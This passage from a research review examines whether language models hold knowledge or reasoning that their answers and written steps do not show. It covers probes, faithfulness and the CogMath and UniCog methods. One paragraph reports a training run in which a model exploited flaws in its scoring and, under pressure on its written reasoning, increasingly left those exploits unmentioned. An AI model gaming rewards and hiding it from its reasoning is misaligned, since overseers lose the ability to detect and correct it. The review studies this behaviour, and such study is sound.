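| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so by this definition Gemma fully knows the fact. But the probe scores both right answers below 0.5, so as a classifier it would reject every answer on the list, and "Volvo" scores only 0.015 higher than "BMW Group". Full knowledge in this sense depends only on the ranking and does not imply confidence.

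"Volvo Buses" never appeared among Gemma's 1,000 samples. Across the study, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one in 9% of questions even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter count, which required that no correct answer appeared in any wording, that the database's answer had a probability below 1%, and that K was 1. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because the questions about spouses had more than 200 judged answers each on average, and a random ranking of that many would seldom put the right one first.

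Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to select an answer from the 1,000 samples. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of questions correctly on average, and selecting with the probe raised this to 23.7%, a relative gain of 12%. Selecting the answer with the highest P(a|q) gave 22.3%, 1.4 points less than the probe. They don't report the same test for P(True), their best external score. When they added the correct answer wherever the samples lacked it, accuracy with the probe rose to 32.0%.

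Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained least from this procedure, going from 22.7% to 23.7%. K counts every pair of answers, so a probe can improve it a great deal by ordering the lower-ranked answers better, but reranking depends only on which answer comes top.

### How fair is the comparison?

An internal score establishes hidden knowledge only if it beats every external score, and Gekhman and colleagues tried three. They point out that a single internal score is enough to show that hidden knowledge exists. This means they don't need to try other internal scores, but there are more external scores than anyone can try, and a better one would overturn the result. The choice of external scores matters because without P(True), Llama's gap would have been considerably larger than 14%.

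The probe also had the advantage of being trained on 4,000 labelled answers, while the external scores involved no training. A fairer comparison would be with a classifier trained on the same labels but given only external quantities, such as P(a|q), the answer's length and P(True) under several wordings of the prompt. Gekhman and colleagues do not report one. Their precautions address a different concern, that the probe might learn the tested facts themselves. They also found that a training set half the size gave nearly the same performance, which is consistent with the probe learning a general pattern rather than a list of facts.

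The probe may have learned in part to recognise clean wording rather than truth. Every right answer in the training set was the model's own greedy answer and matched the database's wording exactly, while the wrong answers came from sampling at a high temperature, which makes improbable tokens more common. Recognising clean wording would help the probe pick out the added database answers, which account for the 9%. A preference for probable answers is a weaker explanation, since P(a|q) measures probability directly and did worse. Running the same probe on an untrained network or a general text encoder would show how much of K comes from wording or from plausible pairings of names.

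K's treatment of ties may widen the gap further. In the Volvo example, P(True) gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score of 0.980, and K counts the pair as a failure. The AUROC would count it as half a success, raising the result from 5/8 to 5.5/8. If P(True) often produces such ties near its maximum, K lowers its score more than the probe's.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) gives reason to take the external side seriously, although it covers logic problems and does not rerun Inside-Out. Qwen3-0.6B was given a set of premises and asked whether a conclusion follows. It answered YES in all 1,200 trials, half of which had an invalid conclusion, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe tested on forms of argument absent from its training data had an AUROC of 0.964.

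The logits also contained much of this apparently hidden knowledge. Without any training, the difference between the YES and NO logits distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. The difference was above zero in every trial, so the model always said YES, but it was usually larger for valid conclusions. Moving the cut-off from zero to about 2.9 raised accuracy to 81.0%, and including four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. The probe's AUROC was still higher than that of the logit difference, by 0.076 in this model and 0.008 in Qwen3-8B.

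A bad cut-off cannot explain the Inside-Out results, because K has no cut-off. P(True) increases with z_A − z_B, so it ranks answers exactly as a logit difference would, and Gekhman and colleagues had therefore already compared their probe with the kind of score that Villuri and colleagues recommend. On this comparison, the logic results correspond to relative gaps of about 9% and 1%, against 14% to 57% for facts. The gaps may be smaller for logic because a logic problem includes all the information needed to solve it, while a fact has to come from the model's weights. The measures also differ, since the AUROC compares answers across problems.

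Villuri and colleagues found that when models wrote their own conclusions, a classifier using ten simple features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. With careful labels and a 4-billion-parameter model, its AUROC was 0.947, against 0.818 for the probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, which can be detected from the text alone. Names of spouses and companies offer fewer such clues, but Inside-Out has no text-only baseline to measure the effect of those that remain.

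The training imbalance recurs in work on multiple-choice questions. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained one probe to identify the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose, in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The probe for the correct option was consistently more accurate than the model's own answers. A bias towards option A would be enough to produce this gap, even though the logits might still rank the options well.

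### Answers that the output probabilities already show

An answer that a model does not output can still be visible in its output probabilities. In the invented example, greedy decoding produces "Istanbul", but "Ankara" has the second-highest probability.

*Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024; published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026) measured how common this is in nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Its measure, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which one of the k most probable tokens matches the right answer. For Llama-3-8B on questions drawn from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, the paper reports 17.2% for the single most probable token and 57.9% for the top five. Its breakdown by subject popularity gives lower top-five figures, from 48.3% for the most popular subjects to 36.9% for the least popular, and these cannot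 average to 57.9%.

The matching rule is also lenient. A token counts if it shares three consecutive letters with the right answer, so "Parma" would match "Paris". Llama-3-8B scores about 90% with k = 100, but it is hard to say how much of this is knowledge without knowing how often 100 plausible tokens would match by accident.

A second experiment avoids the problem because the model has to complete its answer. The prompt allowed the model to reply "unsure". When it did, Tao and colleagues instead took the most probable informative token and let the model continue from there. For the most popular subjects in DBpedia, accuracy rose from 11.2% to 23.0% in Llama-3-70B and from 9.8% to 13.6% in Llama-3-8B, but only from 16.5% to 16.7% in Mistral-7B. Replacing "unsure" with a guess cannot lower this score, but a gain of 11.8 percentage points shows that Llama-3-70B had some knowledge of the answers.

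Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, supplied the first token of the right answer and let the model write the rest. They tested 16 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, and excluded single-token answers. On three sets of English questions, supplying the correct first token corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. Random first tokens lowered accuracy.

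Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" may guess Paris without having known the answer. To separate recognition from this kind of guessing, Sok and colleagues paired questions whose answers were of the same type, such as two cities, and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's. They matched the two tokens for the probability the model had assigned them, and used only questions where the correct token was not among the model's main candidates. A model that was only guessing from the token should continue both tokens with equal confidence. Llama-3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen-2.5 7B and Gemma-3 12B continued the correct token more confidently in 60% to 67% of questions, where chance is 50%.

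This is recognition measured from outputs alone. It also suggests an external score that Inside-Out did not include, based on the model's confidence in every token of the answer after the first. Such a score might do better than P(a|q) on answers that the model can complete but rarely starts. However, Sok and colleagues found that Llama-3.1 8B usually continued its own wrong start more confidently than the right one, so a search over 36 possible first characters gained little. In its best cases, the probe in Inside-Out did better, ranking the right answer above everything the model had proposed.

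In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested for unspoken facts without using probabilities, which let them include commercial models. Three of the researchers also worked on Inside-Out. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models the text that comes before each fact, then either had the models continue the text or added a question at the end. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it in either format, and as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two in each direction. For example, they might ask where the band Oasis first played, and which band first played at that club.

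GPT-5 and Gemini-3 models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. Part of that difference comes from the definitions, because encoding requires passing at least one of two tests, while direct recall requires passing all of four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would meet the first standard 99% of the time and the second only 66% of the time, even with no difference between storage and recall. Using eight answers per question reduces the effect of chance but doesn't make the two standards equally strict.

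Other results are harder to explain this way. On closed-book questions, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When models could choose from a list, reverse questions were no harder than those in the original direction, so the models recognised answers they had failed to produce. Reasoning before answering also let models built for it recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall without reasoning, compared with at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

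Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge that seems hidden may need the right context to come out. If so, even someone who defines abilities by behaviour could accept it as knowledge, because some prompt would produce it. To test this, researchers could take the 9% of facts that the Inside-Out probe ranked first and the model never produced, and see whether the original Wikipedia text or some reasoning brings them out more often than facts with a low K. If neither does, the probe has found a pattern with no known effect on what the model can do.

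### Whose knowledge does the probe read?

Many probes predict from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. A high AUROC may then mean only that the probe detects hard questions. Obscure subjects are hard for every model, so another model's activations might indicate a question's difficulty equally well.

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) found that features of the question account for much of the reported success in predicting false answers. Controlling for these features substantially reduced the part that could reflect a model's awareness of its own knowledge. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) found that a predictor trained on the past successes and failures of several models performed about as well as predictors specific to one model.

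*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Chi, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something, and that they look the same whether the recalled association is true or false. In the Volvo example, BMW was by far Gemma's preferred answer, yet the probe ranked it near the bottom. This is a counterexample to a strong version of the claim, but one example cannot show how often this happens.

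Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, think that such studies may have missed a real signal. They look for privileged knowledge, which is information about a model's own success that an observer cannot recover from the question alone. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each question. To predict whether each model would answer correctly, they trained separate probes on its own activations, on those of each other model, and on embeddings from a text-embedding model.

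On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage in predicting its success. Gemma's activations did help to predict its success on facts, but they were also unusually good at predicting the other two models' success, so they may just contain more information about questions.

This comparison is weak because two models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Suppose a probe on Gemma's activations could predict Gemma's success perfectly, using information that only Gemma has. It would also predict Llama's success correctly on about 80% of the factual questions. Llama's own probe and Gemma's could therefore score equally even if both models had privileged information.

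Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the probes on disagreement subsets, which contain only the questions that one model of a pair got right and the other got wrong. They still trained the probes on the full set. If they had trained only on disagreements, Gemma's success would always have meant Llama's failure, so a probe could have predicted Llama's result by detecting Gemma's and reversing it.

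On these subsets, a model's own activations gave better predictions for all three models on all three sets of factual questions. The researchers put the advantage at about 5%, but this is not five percentage points of accuracy. It is the share of the distance to a perfect score that the model's own activations close:

share closed = (AUROC_own − AUROC_other) / (1 − AUROC_other)

In a later analysis that added the larger Qwen-3-32B as an observer, the AUROC differences for the three original models were between 0.015 and 0.034, and seven of the nine remained statistically significant. For Gemma on the TriviaQA questions, the difference was 0.034, which closed 6.8% of the gap to a perfect score. Those two figures imply an AUROC of about 0.50 for the best other model and 0.53 for Gemma itself. These values are averages over layers, including early ones that carry little signal. In the best layers,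 the same calculation gives about 0.56 for Gemma's own probe. A model's activations do appear to carry their own signal about facts, but it is weak on the questions where it matters most.

The test may also exaggerate the size of that signal. On a disagreement subset, the other model succeeds exactly where the target model fails, so any private information about the other model's success predicts the opposite of the target model's result. This alone can reduce the accuracy of the other model's probe to chance or below. Ashuach and colleagues note that probes on other models lost more accuracy than probes on the model's own activations, and they argue that harder questions would have lowered the accuracy of both equally. The reversed signal would produce the same pattern. A gap between the two probes is therefore good evidence that at least one of the models has private information, but it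 does not measure how much the target model has.

For mathematics, a model's own activations gave no advantage, even on disagreement subsets. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the differences in the later analysis were between −0.011 and −0.004, including for Qwen-3-32B. On GSM1K, a set of school-level word problems, other models' activations were better at most depths, although each disagreement subset held only 142 to 216 questions. A plausible reason is that the difficulty of a mathematical problem is visible in the problem itself, while success on a factual question depends on what a particular model retained from its training. The results by layer fit this explanation. For facts, the advantage was close to zero in the early layers and became reliably positive from around layer 10 to 15, while for MATH there was no trend.

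Much of the probes' signal came simply from the names and nouns in each factual question. When the researchers removed all the other words, the probes kept between 54% and 75% of their advantage over chance. Whether a model correctly answers a question about an opera singer depends largely on whether the singer's name appeared often enough in its training data, and its activations reflect that before it processes what the question asks.

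These probes would all have a K of 0 because they are given no answers to rank. *Masked by Consensus* shows that activations contain some model-specific information about whether an answer will be right, while *Inside-Out* concerns which answer is right. Gekhman and colleagues did not test whether Llama's activations could rank Gemma's candidate answers as well as Gemma's own do. This test would be most informative for facts that only one of the two models can produce.

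## Reasoning that answers and written steps do not show

The answer to a reasoning problem does not show how the model reached it. A model may answer wrongly after reaching a correct intermediate conclusion, or answer correctly using a method very different from the one it describes when asked. Researchers have examined models' activations for evidence of both.

### Causal questions

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested whether models reach conclusions about cause and effect that their answers don't express. The test questions come from CLADDER, a collection of short stories about what causes what, each followed by a yes-or-no question. In the 80 main test items, the story contradicts common sense, for example by stating that smoking prevents lung cancer, and the right answer is the one that follows from the story. The nine models were Qwen2.5-Instruct in seven sizes from 0.5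 to 72 billion parameters, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat.

Each question also had a reversed version, which asked whether the effect causes the cause. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt. They trained a linear probe to predict the causal direction, using only stories that agree with common sense, then applied it unchanged to the other stories. The probe was at least 96.9% accurate in every model, while the models' own answers were right between 35.0% and 52.5% of the time. Larger models did little better than the smallest.

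Ding and Zhang checked the probe in several ways. The last two checks in this table cover only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Doubt | Check | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The researchers chose a flattering layer | Use layer 8 or 16 in every model | At least 92% |
| The probe memorises topics | Give each cause-effect pair a random label | 64% to 69% |
| Any direction would work | Use random directions | 55% to 66% |
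| The middle layers already contain a finished answer | Convert their activations directly into yes or no | 50% to 58% |
| The probe depends on the wording | Test it on new wordings | 67% on average |
| The probe depends on the dataset | Test it on two parts of another set, CounterBench | 84% and 91% at layer 24, 51% and 61% at layer 16 |

These checks do not establish what the probe detects. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that its label is partly confounded with the format of the question. A probe could do well by detecting whether the question names the two events in the same order as the story, which requires no conclusion about causes. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe on layer 4 of 28 was already 98.8% accurate on the common-sense stories. The model could plausibly have matched word order by that layer, but that is early for it to have reached a causal conclusion. The random-label control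 can't exclude this shortcut, because it gave each question and its reversed version the same label.

The two scores may not measure the same thing. Several models had a probe accuracy of 99.4%, which is 159 out of 160 and impossible with 80 items. The probe score apparently covers both versions of each question, while the answer score covers only one.

A tendency to answer yes is a simpler explanation for the wrong answers than the one Ding and Zhang give, that the models revert to common sense. Models that reverted to common sense should do well when the story agrees with it and worse than chance when it doesn't, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 53.7% of the first kind of question right and 50.0% of the second. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat answered yes to every question and scored 47.5%, the share of questions whose right answer is yes. Qwen3-0.6B also answered yes to all of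 Villuri and colleagues' logic problems, but its logits still mostly ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones. An AUROC for the yes and no logits would show whether the same is true of the models Ding and Zhang tested.

Changing the question was enough to get the causal direction from the models. When the options were "c → e" and "e → c", Mistral and the Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters chose correctly in 95% to 100% of cases. The right option was always A, but a preference for A cannot fully explain this result, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose A less than 40% of the time when A was "Yes, c causes e" and B was "No, c does not cause e". The causal direction isn't hidden, in the sense that Gekhman and colleagues use for facts, if a behavioural test finds it as reliably as the probe does.

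Ding and Zhang also wrote new stories that separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. They say they base their claim about the probe on these stories, where the label is cleaner. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the probe and the model's yes-or-no answers were both right about every story. When they left two closely matched kinds of story out of the probe's training, its accuracy on one of them fell to 8.3%, while the model's answers were still all correct.

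Three interventions in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct add little evidence. Removing the main direction in which a question and its reversed version differ reduced the difference between their output probabilities by 96.3%. This is roughly what one would expect from deleting the main difference between two prompts just before the output. Varying the activation along this direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points.

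In the third intervention, the researchers replaced the whole activation at the last token with one from a common-sense question that the model had answered correctly. This corrected 24 of 42 wrong answers, compared with 13 when the activation came from a random question. But only the conversion into probabilities follows the last layer, so the patch makes the model give the other question's answer and cannot show what the model had worked out about the original one. Overall, the study gives good reason to distrust plain yes-or-no tests of causal reasoning, but not to conclude that the models reason correctly but give wrong answers.

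### Signals about intermediate answers

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before their final answer. They often reach an answer, write "wait", and check it or try another method, sometimes several times. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether activations indicate which of these intermediate answers are correct. It used QwQ-32B and five R1-Distill models. The R1-Distill models have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and were trained on reasoning written by the larger DeepSeek-R1.

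The researchers split the written reasoning wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" signalled a new attempt. Gemini 2.0 Flash, another language model, extracted the answer from each piece and compared it with the correct one. The probe then used the last-layer activation at the end of each piece to predict whether that piece's answer was correct. The probe could be a small neural network, but a linear probe was often enough.

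The strongest result was an AUROC above 0.9 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, although that test included only 104 intermediate answers to 25 problems. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the researchers also tested each probe on other datasets. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, MATH competition problems, and KnowLogic multiple-choice logic questions:

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
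| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

In this model, the probe trained on logic ranked answers better on all three mathematical datasets than on logic itself. The low scores in the last column therefore seem to come mainly from the logic questions being harder to predict. Zhang and colleagues say that transfer between logic and mathematics is unreliable, and this was true of the probe's calibration, meaning how well its scores work as probabilities. Its average error was between 0.03 and 0.10 on the dataset it was trained on, but 0.31 when the researchers applied the logic probe to AIME.

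Activations gave some indication of whether an intermediate answer would be correct even before it appeared. On MATH, a probe was 79% accurate at the end of a piece of reasoning and about 65% accurate a tenth of the way through. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because 77% of this model's intermediate answers on MATH were correct, so always predicting "correct" would be about as accurate. AUROC is a better measure here because a probe can't raise it just by favouring the more common outcome.

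The researchers then used the probe to end the reasoning early. A program stopped R1-Distill-Llama-8B at the first intermediate answer whose score passed a threshold, and took that as the final answer:

| Stopping rule on MATH | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never stop early | 88.6% | – |
| Stop at a score of 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Stop at a score of 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

Stopping after a fixed number of answers was clearly worse. At about the same length, it reached 82.5%, while the probe with a threshold of 0.80 reached 87.4%.

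### Why the model goes on reasoning

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models encode whether an answer is right but do not fully use this information. Other explanations of the result are possible.

As with the probes on factual questions, this probe may mainly detect which problems are easy. This is a serious possibility in mathematics, where Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own activations predicted its success no better than another model's did. A probe that detected easy problems would also save tokens, by stopping the model early on them and letting it continue on hard ones. Researchers could test whether the probe mainly detects easy problems by calculating its AUROC separately for each problem, using only problems where the model reached both right and wrong answers.

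The text may contain the same information. If a model has reached the same number three times by different methods, a reader can tell from the text that the number is probably right. Stopping after a fixed number of answers does not use this information. A fairer baseline would be a rule that stops when two successive answers agree, or a classifier trained on the text alone.

A probe did much worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct than on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same base model but writes long reasoning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long reasoning improves a model's ability to check itself. But that training also makes the model write out its checks, and the activation after a written check can reflect the check's result, which could also explain the difference.

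Even if the activations contain a signal about the answer itself, a model that keeps reasoning isn't necessarily failing to use it. The R1-Distill models learned from examples in which DeepSeek-R1 often checked its work, so they may write "wait" because they are imitating those examples. With a threshold of 0.85, stopping early lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. A company that pays for the computing may find that worthwhile, but training that rewards only a correct final answer gives a model no benefit for using fewer tokens.

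The experiment doesn't show whether the model itself uses the signal, because the program that reads the probe stops the model. Researchers could test this by adding the probe's direction to the activations after an intermediate answer and checking whether the model finishes sooner. If it does, and random directions have no such effect, then the signal has some influence on when the model stops.

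### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

An intervention of this kind supports the next example. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs made of 30 million features, only a few of which are active at any time. They could then trace which features strengthen or weaken which others on the way to the output for a given prompt.

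One prompt was "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The trace led from "Dallas" to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the output "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model had used an intermediate step that it never wrote down, although the trace also showed a shortcut that bypassed this step.

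For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the trace showed two paths that run in parallel. The approximate path estimates the size of the sum:

1. Some features respond to adding a number near 57.
2. They activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60.
3. This activates a feature for sums near 92.

The exact path finds the last digit:

1. Some features respond to a number that ends in 9.
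2. They contribute to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.
3. This activates a feature for sums that end in 5.

The output combines the two, giving 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The approximate values don't fit together exactly because the labels are rough. The researchers assigned each feature's label by looking at how the feature responds to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

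When asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. This is the method taught in schools, and it partly matches the trace, since the exact path uses the last digits, 6 and 9. But the trace contains no carried 1. The schoolbook carry raises the tens digit from 8 to 9, whereas in the trace the 9 comes from the approximate path, because 95 is closer to 92 than 85 is.

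The best evidence that the feature for adding 6 and 9 does what its label says comes from a journal citation. The feature is also active when the model has to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. A label such as "arithmetic problems" would therefore have been too narrow.

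The trace may still be incomplete. The substitute reproduces the original model imperfectly and does not explain where the model's attention heads attend. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that the cases they present are the successes. The evidence that the two paths exist is therefore stronger than the evidence that the model has no third path that uses a carry. This example also covers only one sum in one model, so it does not show how often such explanations are wrong.

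### Why written reasoning counts as behaviour

A model writes an explanation one token at a time, like any other text. Attention gives the model access to activations from earlier tokens, so it could in principle describe its method accurately. But nothing in this process automatically puts the feature for adding 6 and 9 into words. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and that training separately shaped how it adds. The explanation is therefore behavioural evidence of how the model responds when asked about its method. Anthropic points out in its summary of the research that people are in a similar position, since even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their brains work.

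The model explained 36 + 59 after giving its answer, so the explanation cannot have helped to produce that answer. Steps that a model writes before its answer can help to produce it, because the model computes the answer from text that includes those steps. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it accurately describes what led to the answer. Steps can influence an answer without being faithful, for example if they leave out a hint that also influenced it.

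Training can make such omissions more common. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in which a small training run put pressure on a model's written reasoning. The model used terms related to exploiting flaws in the scoring 61% less often, but the share of these exploits that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

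Written reasoning can be informative when there is no direct pressure on it. At the start of the run, the model mentioned nearly nine in ten of its shortcuts, so someone reading the text at that stage would have learned about most of them without access to activations. In a comparable run without direct pressure on the reasoning, such mentions stayed roughly constant.

There is also evidence that written steps help models answer correctly. When Zhang and colleagues stopped R1-Distill-Llama-8B after a fixed number of answers, its accuracy fell from 88.6% to as low as 82.5%, so the later steps must have corrected some errors. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, models that reasoned before answering recalled many facts that they could not otherwise recall.

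The causal questions are a less certain example. On one version of the test, worked examples of written reasoning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 11.3% to 78.7%. But the right answer was always yes, and Ding and Zhang attribute the gain to a general rule that the examples supplied.

Written steps are more likely to matter when a problem is too long to solve without them. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of successive operations before it has to produce a token. Adding two small numbers fits within that limit, but a long proof may require the model to write down some intermediate results and use them later. Those written steps are then part of the computation, even if they leave out much of what happens between one token and the next.

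Researchers can test whether a written step affects a model's answer by editing the step. Suppose a model writes "6 + 9 = 15" before answering 95. Researchers could change the 15 to 16 and let the model continue. If it now answers 96, the written step affected the answer. If it still answers 95, it either detected the error or calculated the sum another way. This test works on any model that lets users supply the start of its reasoning, but it cannot reveal what the text leaves out. Researchers need other evidence to find omitted reasoning, such as the activations or, as in Google's training run, signs of a shortcut in the finished solution.

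## UniCog: inferring abilities from mathematical solutions

Written solutions may contain patterns that a human reader would miss, even if they leave out part of the reasoning. In *UniCog*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2026) used a small neural network to turn each sentence of a solution into a long list of numbers, then looked in these numbers for traces of the abilities the solution required. They studied DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. They present the method as an analysis of the models' cognition, and it works even for GPT-4o, whose activations outside researchers cannot record.

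The abilities come from CogMath, an earlier behavioural test by an overlapping group. Jiayu Liu is the first author of both papers.

### Nine versions of one problem

*CogMath* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model that solves a problem has mastered it. It rewrites each problem in nine ways, which cover understanding the problem, solving it and looking back over the solution. In one problem, Ali has $21 and Leila gives him half of her $100, so Ali ends up with $71. The last column shows how often GPT-4 passed each version on MATH, a collection of competition problems. GPT-4 solved 75.8% of the original problems.

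| Version | Change to the problem about Ali | Expected response | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Paraphrase | New names and wording | $71 | 73.7% |
| 2. Disruption | Random word order within each clause | "Unsolvable" | 58.9% |
| 3. Missing condition | No amounts of money | "Unsolvable" | 59.6% |
| 4. Redundant condition | Ali counts his money twice beforehand | $71 | 73.2% |
| 5. Analogy | A similar story about comic books | Answer to the new problem | 69.5% |
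| 6. New numbers | $30 and $120 | $90 | 63.2% |
| 7. Redefinition | "Half" means one third | About $54.33 | 61.1% |
| 8. Intermediate step | A question about one step of the solution | An explanation | 94.3% |
| 9. Backward reasoning | Ali ends up with $71; how much did Leila have? | $100 | 72.7% |

A model gets credit for a problem only if it passes all nine versions. Under this rule, GPT-4's score fell from 75.8% to 39.3% on MATH and from 95.4% to 67.1% on the school-level problems of GSM8K. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 98.2% to 44.8% on MATH. Liu and colleagues conclude that ordinary tests overestimate models' mathematical ability by 30% to 40%. Scores also dropped on a new set of exam questions from Chinese exercise books, so memorised test items cannot fully explain the drops.

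Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all nine versions. A model with an independent 95% chance of passing each version would pass all nine only 63% of the time. Errors in the test also contribute, because GPT-4 wrote the new versions and worked out several of the reference answers. Human checkers reviewed the reference answers for four of the versions and accepted between 95.2% and 98.6% of them. If the errors were independent, about 13% of problems would have at least one wrong reference answer, and a flawless model would fail those problems.

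The scores for single versions are more informative. Paraphrasing and irrelevant details lowered GPT-4's score by only two or three percentage points, while new numbers and redefined terms lowered it by 13 to 15. Redefined terms were also the hardest for DeepSeek-R1.

The two unsolvable versions are harder to interpret, because any response except the original answer counts as a pass, even an invented wrong number. A model fails if it unscrambles the sentences about Ali and answers $71, although a careful person could do the same. Liu and colleagues attribute such failures to "over-correction", in which a model turns an unsolvable problem into a familiar solvable one. With scrambled text, the model may simply have worked out what the problem meant. GPT-4 also gave the original answer to about 40% of the problems with a missing condition, which is more worrying unless many of those problems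 were still solvable.

### From a sentence to a sparse vector and back

CogMath shows which versions of a problem a model fails. Liu and colleagues built UniCog to find out how the model's processing differs between these versions. They use a latent variable model in which each sentence X is generated from a hidden vector Z, which they call the "latent mind". Z is drawn from a fixed distribution p(Z) and determines the probability of each possible sentence.

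Nobody can observe Z, so one network infers it from the sentence and a second network tries to regenerate the sentence from it. Both start as copies of the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. Take the sentence "Half of 100 is 50, so Ali has 71 dollars":

1. The first network, called the posterior model, takes in the whole sentence and computes 14,336 numbers, none of them negative.
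2. It keeps the 512 largest and sets the others to zero. The result is a sparse vector μ.
3. Z is μ plus a little random noise.
4. The second network, called the surrogate likelihood model, receives Z and writes a sentence one token at a time.

In symbols, where T(X) is the posterior network's summary of the sentence, W and b are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero:

μ = top 512 of ReLU(W · T(X) + b)

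The probability of the whole sentence, p(X|Z), is the product of its token probabilities. *Inside-Out* computes the probability of an answer in the same way, but without Z in the context.

Ideally, training would maximise log p(X), the log probability of the sentence when every possible Z is taken into account. That is infeasible to calculate, so the researchers maximise a quantity that can never exceed it, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

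ELBO = E[log p(X|Z)] − KL(q(Z|X) ‖ p(Z))

Here q(Z|X) is the distribution that the posterior network assigns to Z, and E is the average over it. The first term is high when the second network can regenerate the sentence. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(q ‖ p) = average under q of log(q / p)

The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The ELBO is a lower bound on log p(X) because it equals log p(X) minus the KL divergence between q(Z|X) and the true distribution of Z given the sentence.

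The second term of the ELBO penalises large values in μ. The prior p(Z) is a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation σ of 0.01 in every dimension. If q has the same σ, as the paper's notation suggests, the penalty is

KL(q(Z|X) ‖ p(Z)) = ‖μ‖² / 2σ² = 5,000 ‖μ‖²

A single value of 0.1 lowers the log probability by 50 units, so training favours large values only where they help considerably to regenerate the sentence.

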